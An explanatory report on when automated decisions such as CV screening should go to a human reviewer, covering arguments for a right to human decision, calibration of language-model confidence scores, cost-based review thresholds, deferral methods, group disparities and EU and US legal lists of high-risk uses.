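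Huq objects that many laws list all the facts that count. If a benefit depends only on income, a claimant's other circumstances are irrelevant. He also points out that people, like software, rely on generalisations, and that software can take individual evidence into account.

Language models have strengthened this objection. Citron wrote about software that fixed the outcome for each set of facts in advance. A language model, however, can read Marta's letter about the hospital's stores and take it into account even though no programmer foresaw it. Defenders of the premise can still argue that someone with authority should decide whether an unusual circumstance counts, because that requires judging what the rule is for.

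Human judgement can also work against justice. Binns recognises that it can conflict with consistency, and that it creates a new inequity if only some people's cases get it.

Huq thinks statistical evidence is good enough for predictions, but concedes that punishment deters people only if it depends on what they actually did. A laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time illustrates the difference between statistical evidence and evidence about a particular case. Its owner, who is out, can be 90% sure that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed another colour. On this reasoning, an agency that accuses a claimant of fraud needs evidence about that claimant's conduct, not just a resemblance to past fraudsters. Huq does not think this justifies a general right to a human decision, since software may have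 evidence about the individual and a person may rely on statistics.

#### Mercy

Mercy is needed when the facts are right and the rule applies. Suppose a woman misses an appointment and the rules allow the welfare office to stop her payments, but an official lets her keep them because her mother had just died. Huq objects that nobody can have a right to mercy, because the official is free to refuse it. But the woman could have a right to ask someone who has the power to grant it.

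This premise fits penalties better than competitions. If the retailer takes pity on one applicant, another loses the place. Mercy can also be unfair, as sentencing is, if officials show it more readily to people who resemble them.

#### When accuracy does not improve

The last premise is the hardest to defend. Huq writes that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". He doubts that people always show more respect than machines. A hurried official may humiliate a welfare claimant, while users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq, suggests the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

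In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) examines the reasons for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". He wants the law to support people's agency in ways other than putting a human in the loop.

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) takes the opposite position, arguing that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off.

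A right to human review is much easier to defend if reviewers leave the number of errors unchanged than if they add errors. In the first case, claimants get a hearing and the organisation pays for it. In the second, some people lose a job or a benefit so that others can have a human decision, and those who lose out have a complaint too. Offering review on request meets part of Huq's point about dignity, since people who would rather not explain themselves to an official can keep the machine's decision.

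Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. This requires more than accurate confidence scores, since the system must also avoid relying on flawed training data and meet the industry's usual standards of performance. But he considers machines unsuitable where there is too little past data or where a decision has an ethical component. He regarded this as a technical limit, but now that language models can discuss ethical questions fluently, it also needs a moral defence.

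### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what the human should do. They distinguish nine roles for that person, shown here with invented examples from Marta's retailer.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adapt results to circumstances | A recruiter notices that Marta's stores job was a planning job |
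| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A manager halts all rejections after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A recruiter explains to Marta why she was unsuccessful |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A recruiter hears Marta's own account of her work |
| Accountability | Take responsibility for the outcome | A named manager answers for the rejection |
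| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something about automation | The privacy notice mentions a "recruitment team" |
| Friction | Slow the process down | The system can send only as many rejections as staff can read |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | The retailer keeps a recruiter on the payroll |
| Interface | Help people use the system | An assistant enters answers for an applicant who cannot use the form |

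A recruiter must be able to change the result if her role is to correct errors. If her role is to give honest reasons, she must know how the software reached the result but doesn't need the power to change it. If her role is to take the blame, she only has to be present. A retailer could therefore truthfully say that it has a human in the loop even if that person can neither correct Marta's record nor explain her score.

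Crootof and colleagues also warn against the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers have used since the 1950s to divide work. Lawmakers fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for the software's weaknesses and expect the strengths of both. They may instead get human slowness and bias together with the software's rigidity.

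A collision in 2017 shows how the combination can fail. The USS John S. McCain, a US Navy destroyer, had a new navigation system that let steering control pass between stations. The notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong one. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

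Under the error argument, the reviewer needs to fill the corrective role. Under the entitlement argument, the reviewer mainly needs to fill the justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles, although a hearing is of little use if the reviewer cannot change the result. One recruiter can fill all of these roles, but not if they have only a few seconds per file and see only a score.

### Routing by confidence and routing by category

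The error argument supports sending low-confidence cases to a person. In the table of 10,000 decisions, the reviewer improved the results for those cases but worsened them for the rest. As the software improves, fewer cases fall below the confidence threshold, so reviewers have less to do.

The entitlement argument supports sending whole categories of decision to a person. What the retailer owes Marta depends on what it denies her, and it owes her no less when the software's confidence is 99% than when it is 55%. Better software therefore does not reduce the number of cases that reviewers receive. Under this argument, the software can still handle Jonas's handwritten interview time, because a mistake there denies him nothing important.

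The error argument can also justify human review of some categories of decision. A wrongful dismissal does far more harm than a wrong interview time, so it is worth paying someone to look for even a rare error. But this no longer holds once the software is so accurate that reviewers add more errors than they correct. An organisation that keeps human review of dismissals after that point has to rely on the entitlement argument.

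The arguments also differ on when the review should happen. To prevent harm, a reviewer has to see the case before the decision takes effect. A hearing can come later if the organisation can still reverse the decision, which is easier when it has blocked an account than when it has rejected someone from a trainee scheme that is now full.

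## Confidence scores and where to set the threshold

Routing decisions by confidence works only if the score tracks how often the software is right and the threshold reflects the harm errors cause and the effort reviews take. Marta's retailer could not be sure of either condition. Its software scored a wrong rejection at 94%, and its threshold was a round number, 90%, that may have been chosen without weighing harm and effort.

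### Where the scores come from

A conventional classifier gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. If "reject" gets 0.94 and "advance" gets 0.06, the output is "reject" with a confidence score of 94%. Developers train the classifier to give high numbers to the right answers in past cases, but this does not guarantee that the scores are calibrated.

Language models offer more choices of confidence score. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared three. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the letter it gives as its answer when asked for a one-letter answer. Stated (or "verbalised") confidence is the percentage the model gives when asked how confident it is. For self-consistency, Grimbly put each question to the model ten times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one.

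Vendors of commercial models often restrict access to token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. Customers without that access have to rely on stated confidence, which takes one request, or on agreement between runs, which takes several. Agreement can also mislead, because ten runs that start from the same faulty record may all conclude that Marta has no planning experience.

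The score also has to cover the whole decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that high confidence in each word on a scanned page does not imply high confidence in the whole document. If software extracts five facts from a CV and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 90%, assuming the errors are unrelated. Marta's score had a similar flaw because it left out the chance that the extracted facts were wrong.

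### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an evaluator takes cases with known answers, groups them by confidence score, and compares each group's average score with the share of cases the system got right.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, compared a model's confidence with its results on an unusually hard task. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. It stated a probability for each and then attempted them all. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model solved 9 of the other 87.

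| Stated confidence | Problems | Average confidence | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each band weighted by its number of cases. Here it is 0.513, or about 51 percentage points.

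The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. At 94% confidence, the squared difference is 0.88 for a wrong answer and less than 0.01 for a right one. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by reporting 50% confidence every time.

A third measure, AUROC, depends only on how the scores rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.714. Its percentages were far too high, but they did help to distinguish the problems it was more likely to get right from those it was less likely to get right.

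Open mathematical problems are much harder than most office work, and the model chose these itself, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about CV screening. But the distinction between calibration and ranking applies everywhere. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can have an ECE of zero and still give right and wrong answers identical scores. The retailer's software was right about 9,200 of 10,000 applicants. If it gave every output a score of 92%, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which files to review.

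Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. An organisation with enough checked cases can replace each raw score with the accuracy it has observed at that score. This usually leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one will still score higher.

### Language models' calibration in 2025 and 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 for an answer and a percentage on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and admitted it by stating 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although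 it was one of Google's newest.

A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer's confidence estimates were almost as good as those of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although the volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and the model answered 82.7%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, which matters to companies that choose a small model to save money.

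Part of the overconfidence comes from how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. The researchers then showed the tuned models identical answers, sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers elicited confidence.

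The retailer might therefore get better confidence scores by presenting the rejection to the software in a new request, as somebody else's proposal, and asking how likely it is to be right, rather than asking the software how sure it is of a rejection it has just produced. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this reduced overconfidence without retraining. They tested models of modest size on exam questions, so the retailer should first try the method on its own applications.

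Buyers have to test a model's calibration themselves. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers publish results on dozens of benchmarks when they release a model, but none of the releases it examined reported calibration.

### Confident errors

A threshold catches only errors with low confidence scores, and on some tasks the errors have the highest scores. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six leading models judged an author's age from a text. Three of them were wrong more often when their confidence was higher. An organisation that reviewed those models' low-confidence outputs would have been checking the answers more likely to be right. This was one narrow task, but like much CV screening, it involved judging a person from their writing.

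Confident errors also become more common when new cases differ from those the developers used. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. On ordinary images, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers made the rest more accurate. This benefit gradually disappeared as the researchers altered the images more severely, and for the most overconfident models, setting those answers aside made the rest less accurate.

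### Drift after deployment

Calibration can deteriorate even if nobody changes the software. Kopanitsa (2026), *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation used in routine care. All four had passed validation, and their settings stayed the same. Calibration drifted in every one, often before their ability to rank patients declined noticeably. The deterioration tracked changes in which data arrived, and how late, more closely than it tracked changes in the patients. The study covered only four anonymous systems in one organisation, so it cannot establish how common this is, but the same thing could plausibly happen elsewhere. If the retailer adds a "skills" box to its web form and applicants stop listing skills in their CVs, software that reads only the CVs will find fewer skills and reject people with confidence scores as high as before.

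A score's calibration can fail while its ranking stays accurate, so an organisation that monitors only ranking may miss the problem. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found that a score still ranked teenagers by risk about as well as before, but its estimates of their absolute risk became unreliable. A fixed threshold depends on those estimates. When most of the error was a uniform shift up or down, correcting the shift worked more reliably than rebuilding the model from a small number of recent cases.

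Drift also changes how much work reaches reviewers. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) mentions a sepsis detection model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, after which its operators temporarily switched it off.

### Miscalibration within groups

A confidence score can be calibrated overall but wrong for each group. Suppose the retailer's software gives 1,000 rejections a confidence score of 94%. Half the rejections are of applicants from shops, and 98% of those are right. The other half are of applicants from hospitals, and only 90% of those are right. The software is right 94% of the time overall, so a test that pools the applicants would not reveal the error in either group.

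*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compared confidence with accuracy across groups in a statistical model trained on survey data. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for people in the "Asian/other" category with some college education, and by 11.6 points for Hispanic college graduates. A single threshold therefore allowed different error rates for different groups.

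Irrelevant details can also distort the scores. *Calibrated?* (2026) added a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where it made no difference to the answer. Most models became less accurate and less well calibrated. Their confidence also tended to fall, so a workflow might send these patients to a human unnecessarily and still miss some of the new errors.

Recalibrating a model for the whole population does not always narrow the gaps between groups. Davis and colleagues studied models that predict complications after surgery, using 1.7 million operations on US veterans over 11 years. They updated the models whenever overall calibration slipped. Depending on the model and period, the updates narrowed the gaps between Black and white patients or between women and men, left them unchanged, or widened them.

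### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the calibrated chance that the software is right about a case, C the cost of an error, r the cost of a review, and h the reviewer's error rate. If the workflow acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If a person reviews the case, the organisation pays for the review and for the reviewer's own mistakes, so the expected cost is r + hC. Acting alone is at least as cheap when

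(1 − p)C ≤ r + hC.

Dividing both sides by C and rearranging gives the threshold:

**p ≥ 1 − h − r/C.**

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves the same rule for software that reads financial documents. The table applies the rule to Marta's file, assuming her 94% score was calibrated.

| Cost of an error (C) | Cost of a review (r) | Reviewer's error rate (h) | Threshold | Marta's file at 94% |
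|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £6 | 5% | 0.92 | Software acts alone |
| £2,000 | £6 | 5% | 0.947 | Recruiter reviews |
| £2,000 | £6 | 15% | 0.847 | Software acts alone |

When an error costs £200, letting the software act alone has an expected cost of £12, compared with £16 for human review. When an error costs £2,000, review is cheaper, at £106 compared with £120. But if recruiters get 15% of cases wrong, the expected cost of review at £2,000 per error rises to £306, and the software should act alone.

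Making errors ten times as costly raised the threshold by less than three percentage points. As C grows, r/C shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches but never exceeds 1 − h, because higher stakes make the reviewer's mistakes more expensive as well as the software's. A reviewer with a 5% error rate should not receive cases in which the software has a 96% chance of being right, even if an error would cost a million pounds. An organisation that wants a higher threshold for high-stakes decisions has to find better reviewers or give its existing ones more time and information.

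Estimates of h should come from reviewers working under real conditions, since seeing the software's answer first can make them less accurate. The value of h also varies with the cases. The reviewer in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions corrected 60% of wrong decisions and overturned 10% of right ones, which gave an error rate of 19% on the low-confidence cases and 11% on the rest. Even if this reviewer's time is free, review reduces errors only if 0.6(1 − p) is greater than 0.1p, that is, if p is below about 0.857.

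The value of C depends on whose losses count. If the retailer counts only £20 for the inconvenience of losing a suitable applicant, the threshold falls to 0.65. If C is about £6.30 or less, the threshold falls to zero and no file reaches a recruiter. Including Marta's lost salary and career would make C much larger, but the retailer does not pay for them. The formula does not specify whose losses to include, so a company can follow it exactly and still automate far too much by leaving out the applicant's.

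### Chow's rejection rule

The formula extends an older rule by C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters. Chow let the machine reject an unclear character instead of guessing, with a fixed penalty for each rejection. In the notation used here, the machine rejects an input when p is below 1 − r/C. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) traces research on such rejections back to Chow's 1970 paper.

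Chow's rule is the formula above with h set to zero, so it suits cases in which rejection settles the matter at a known cost, such as when a customer can simply retype an illegible number. If rejection means asking a fallible person, the rule sends too many cases to review. At £2,000 per error and £6 per review, it gives a threshold of 0.997 instead of 0.947. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tested a system for legal cases that passes uncertain ones from a cheap model to a language model and then to a human. It likewise warns that passing a case to a human does not guarantee a better result.

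### Separate thresholds for approval and refusal

So far, every error has had the same cost. In hiring, wrongly rejecting Marta might cost £2,000, while interviewing an unsuitable applicant might waste £200. These unequal costs call for two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a system in which software refuses cases below the lower threshold, approves those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person.

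Let s be the calibrated chance that an applicant is suitable, and suppose again that the reviewer gets 5% of both suitable and unsuitable applicants wrong. The expected costs of the three options are:

- automatic refusal: £2,000 × s
- automatic approval: £200 × (1 − s)
- review: £6 + 0.05 × [£2,000 × s + £200 × (1 − s)]

Automatic refusal is cheapest when s is below about 0.8%, and automatic approval is cheapest when s is above about 63%. The software may therefore invite someone on fairly weak evidence, but it should turn someone away only when refusal is more than 99% likely to be correct.

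That figure is above the 95% ceiling given by 1 − h. The ceiling applies only when a reviewer's mistakes cost as much as the software's. Here, most of the people the software would reject really are unsuitable, so the reviewer's mistakes are usually needless interviews. For Marta's file, where s is 6%, automatic refusal has an expected cost of £120 and review costs about £21. Even with a reviewer who gets 15% of cases wrong, review costs only about £52.

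The result would be different for recruiters who mostly confirm refusals. Their mistakes would be the more serious kind, and the advantage of review could disappear. But if reviewers judge independently, the argument for reviewing refusals is much stronger when mistakes are weighted by seriousness than it is under the single formula.

### Error against coverage

Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the cases the software decides alone, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases decided that way. Engineers plot error rate against coverage in a risk–coverage curve. An error rate is hard to interpret without the coverage, because software that decides only the easiest 5% of cases can have a very low error rate.

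Doku proved the condition under which raising the threshold cannot make the automated decisions less accurate: there must be no band of scores in which the software is right more often than it is above that band. The model's results on the mathematics problems did not meet this condition, because it solved three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89% but failed the only one it rated higher. One problem is too few to draw a conclusion from, but an organisation should look for the same pattern in its own data.

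In Doku's tests, confidence scores worked well when the software was uncertain because it had little data, for instance about a new customer, but badly when the world had changed since the data was collected. In one test on film ratings, scores based on the number of past ratings did no better than setting cases aside at random, because old ratings were plentiful but out of date.

Two systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen GPT-5.4, which takes more of clinicians'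 time.

Estimating the curve takes many checked cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model sends uncertain judgements to a stronger one. With 96 labelled cases for setting the threshold, the system had to send 32% of judgements to the stronger model. With 384 cases, it sent only 13%, and its error rate fell from 5.2% to 2.9%. The organisation should then test the chosen threshold on fresh cases, because it may have fitted the first set well by luck.

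### Limited reviewer time

The formula assumes that a reviewer is available for every case below the threshold. If 1,000 files fall below the threshold and the retailer's recruiters can read only 500 before the deadline, someone has to decide which 500 to leave out. Muric and Minton show that if all errors cost the same and reviewers are always right, the best choice is to review the cases closest to 50%, where the software is most likely to be wrong. In their simulations, additional reviews eventually brought little benefit because most scores were close to 0% or 100%. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the benefit should run out even sooner.

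Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which decisions need review when one kind of error is worse than another. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a review is worth doing only if it could change what the organisation does. They compared an AI model's readings of 500 chest X-rays with those of five radiologists. In one scenario, false alarms were treated as so much worse than missed diagnoses that a diagnosis needed a probability of at least five in six. Review then had no estimated value in an average of 97.4% of the cases where model and radiologist disagreed most, because the radiologist's opinion changed the probability but not enough to change the action. When the two errors were treated as equally bad, the figure was 11.2%.

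Saketos and colleagues modelled a queue in which each case sent to an expert delays the ones behind it, so the cost of review rises with the backlog and the best threshold falls. When the queue in the model is full, the software decides everything. In Marta's case, where an error costs £2,000 and h is 5%, r is £6 on a quiet day, so the threshold is 0.947 and she gets a review. If a backlog raises r to £30, the threshold drops to 0.935 and the software rejects her.

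This may minimise total cost, but two applicants with identical files would get different treatment because one applied on a busy day. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* takes a stricter approach. The organisation first fixes the highest error rate it will tolerate and the number of reviews it can carry out. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the software does not qualify to act alone, and the organisation may not relax the threshold after seeing the test results. It would then have to hire reviewers, improve the software or let people wait.

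### Learning when the reviewer is better

A confidence threshold depends on how well the software handles a case, but not on how well the reviewer would. In an alternative called "learning to defer", a second model learns from past cases where humans do better and passes similar cases to them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal rule when all errors are equally serious, which is to defer if the human is more likely than the software to be right.

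The rule can conflict with a threshold in both directions. On a blurred scan that nobody can read, the software may have a 55% chance of being right and a clerk 50%, so deferring would not help despite the low score. On a hospital CV, the software may have a 90% chance of being right and a recruiter who used to work in a hospital 97%, so deferring would help despite the high score.

With several reviewers, the system can also choose who reviews each case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds each expert's fee to the expected cost of that expert's errors and picks the expert with the lowest total. The method also selects what extra information to buy for the expert, because a document that helps one reviewer may not help another.

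Learned deferral needs a lot of data about the reviewers. Standard training methods require every expert's answer to every training case, so each recruiter would have to read thousands of old files. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40% of the expert answers. The records also go out of date when recruiters leave or gain experience.

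Nalisnick and colleagues identify a more basic limit. People are often better than the software because they know something that isn't in its input, such as what a particular hospital means by "stores assistant". But the deferral model has only the same input, so it cannot reliably predict when that knowledge will matter. If Marta's record contains no sign of planning work, nothing in it indicates that a recruiter with hospital experience should read her CV.

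### Unequal benefits for different groups

Setting aside uncertain cases can make software more accurate overall while widening the accuracy gap between groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on five datasets of photographs, texts and X-rays. In one language task, the software skipped the half of cases it was least confident about. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst-served group but from 77% to 95% on the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst-served group fell as the software skipped more cases.

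The cause was a shortcut in the training data. In the X-ray task, for instance, the software was meant to detect fluid around the lungs. Patients with this condition often have a chest tube to treat it, so the software could learn to detect the tube instead. It may then miss the fluid, with high confidence, in patients who have no tube. These patients most need a doctor because their condition is still untreated. Raising the threshold removes low-confidence errors, which mostly helps other groups, but leaves these high-confidence errors in place.

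Grimbly found a related disadvantage for speakers of 16 African languages. Across seven models, token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. If a model had to keep its error rate as low as in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibration did not raise that share because it did not improve the ranking. The models were fairly small, and some of the gap may be due to the questions being harder for them in those languages. Either way, an organisation that applied the same error limit to everyone would serve English speakers immediately and send nearly all speakers of the African languages to a queue. If it applied the same score threshold instead, the African-language speakers could receive more wrong answers.

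When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, setting cases aside improved accuracy for all groups. Their method requires the developer to know which group each training example belongs to, but many employers and hospitals do not collect that information or face limits on how they can use it. Setting a separate threshold for each group has the same problem. At a minimum, an organisation can report accuracy and coverage separately for the groups it can identify.

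### Random checks of high-confidence cases

When an organisation reviews only low-confidence cases, it learns nothing about the others. Saketos and colleagues show how this can perpetuate a mistake. If early results make the software look more reliable at a certain score than it is, the system stops sending cases with that score to experts, and no later result can correct the estimate. Their algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of reliability for any score with few checked cases, and sends more of those cases to experts until the evidence improves.

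A simpler remedy is to also review a random sample of high-confidence cases. In the earlier example, 9,000 decisions had high confidence and 270 of them were wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about 15 errors. If ten of the 15 concerned hospital staff whose experience the software had misread, the retailer could look for every similar file and fix the extraction step. If reviewers check the sample before the emails go out, the retailer can also reverse the wrong rejections in it.

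Ordinary review is not accurate enough for this purpose. The reviewer in that example would find nine of the 15 errors and wrongly object to about 48 of the 485 correct decisions, so the retailer would conclude that more than 11% of its high-confidence decisions were wrong, when the true figure is 3%. Instead, the retailer could have two recruiters read each sampled file independently, without seeing the score, and a third settle their disagreements. This costs more per file, but the sample is small.

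The sample has to be larger if errors are rare. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the calculation for a sample with no errors. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 1%, an organisation needs 299 cases in a row without an error. For a rate of at most 0.1%, it needs 2,995. These figures assume that the cases are independent, which 300 CVs from the same university course are not. An organisation also needs enough cases from each group it is concerned about, so it may have to sample smaller groups more heavily.

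Random checks are slow to reveal new problems. *Available Guardrails* (2026) simulated a change in the right answers for the same kinds of input. At a severity of 2.5%, monitoring with 2,000 checks detected the change only 11.3% of the time. Kopanitsa recommends also watching for signs that staff can spot without knowing the right answer, such as missing inputs and late data. If the share of CVs with no recorded planning experience doubled in the week after the retailer changed its form, staff could stop the rejections before working out how many were wrong.

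## Decisions sent to a person whatever the score

A sensitive category would have sent Marta's rejection to a person despite its confidence score of 94%. The difficulty is choosing which types of decision to treat as sensitive. The data that the software reads is a poor guide, though it is an obvious place to start.

### Sensitive data and sensitive decisions

Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Under Article 22(4), even where the GDPR lets software decide alone, the decision may not rest on these data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the organisation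 must also safeguard the person's rights.

A decision can use sensitive data without being sensitive itself. Suppose a hospital's catering software uses the fact that a patient is Muslim to suggest a meal without pork. Religion is special-category data, but a patient who wants something else can ask for it. Marta's case is the reverse. The software used only her job titles, qualifications and years of experience, but its rejection lost her a job. A rule based on special-category data would send the meal suggestion to a person but not Marta's rejection.

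Human review can increase the privacy risk for sensitive data, because a reviewer is one more employee who can read it. People want to keep such data private because others may use it against them, so an organisation should limit who has access.

### Criteria for a sensitive category

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, lists "high-risk" uses. Before adding a use, the European Commission must consider the factors in Article 7, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. They include how severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed and whether people can avoid it. Two further criteria for sending a decision to a person, individual circumstances and contested values, come from the entitlement argument.

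Severity in the Act covers both the intensity of a harm and the number of people it affects, but only intensity is a good reason to review individual cases. If a phone company's software overcharges a million customers by £2 each, the company should repair the software rather than review each bill. Severity also varies between people who receive the same decision. A £30 bank charge that only annoys one customer can leave another unable to buy a week's food. A bank that cannot tell these customers apart has to classify the charge by the worse effect.

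Reversibility was central to an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that Canadian federal departments use to grade their automated systems. It described decisions with little impact as "reversible and brief" and those with very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual". But many decisions can be reversed formally but not in practice, such as Marta's rejection once the places are full. Under the AI Act, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible.

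A useful test of whether individual circumstances matter is whether a fact the form has no field for could change the outcome. If a housing office may waive rent arrears for "good reason", a tenant's stay in hospital could matter. If the law requires a taxi licence to be revoked after three convictions, with no exceptions, a reviewer can only check that the convictions belong to the right driver. That check may still be worth making, because losing a licence is a severe penalty.

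A confidence score cannot settle a disagreement about values. When two patients need the last intensive-care bed, doctors may disagree about whether age should count, and no later event will prove either side right. Calibration requires cases with known answers, so if the software learned from past allocations, a score of 95% can only mean that doctors would probably have made the same choice. However, a single doctor has no special authority to settle a question on which society disagrees. The hospital could debate the criteria openly and then apply them consistently. People therefore need to set the rule, but individual review is justified only where the rule leaves a real choice open.

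The last criterion is whether the person can go elsewhere. The criteria in Article 7 include whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome, and whether their age, knowledge or economic position puts them at a disadvantage. Someone turned away by one streaming service can join another, but a welfare claimant has only one welfare office. Job applicants are in between. Marta can apply to other retailers, but if they use the same software, it may misread her CV again. An employer may not know how many competitors have bought the same product.

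### The lists in law

Article 22 of the GDPR has no list of sensitive fields, so each organisation has to judge whether its decisions are serious enough to be covered. The AI Act and the Colorado and California laws do list fields.

| Field | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Yes | Yes, for employees | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private housing | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
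| Lending | Individuals' creditworthiness | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Life and health | Yes, though insurers under a separate state law count as compliant | No |
| Healthcare | Emergency calls; medical devices under separate rules | Yes, with wide exemptions | Yes |
| Public benefits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policing, borders and courts | Yes | No | No |

The EU list also covers biometrics and critical infrastructure. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California's rules cover the provision or denial of a service, while Colorado's also cover prices and other terms that could effectively shut someone out. A loan offer at a prohibitive interest rate could therefore be covered in Colorado.

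Developers must design the high-risk systems on the EU list so that people can oversee them, but being on the list does not by itself require a person to decide each case. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, the Act generally also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

#### The Article 6(3) exceptions

A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it performs one of four limited tasks. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, illustrate these limits.

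| Exception | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Replacing it with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in decisions | Showing where completed eligibility checks depart from earlier ones, for a person to review | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
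| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result for the case |

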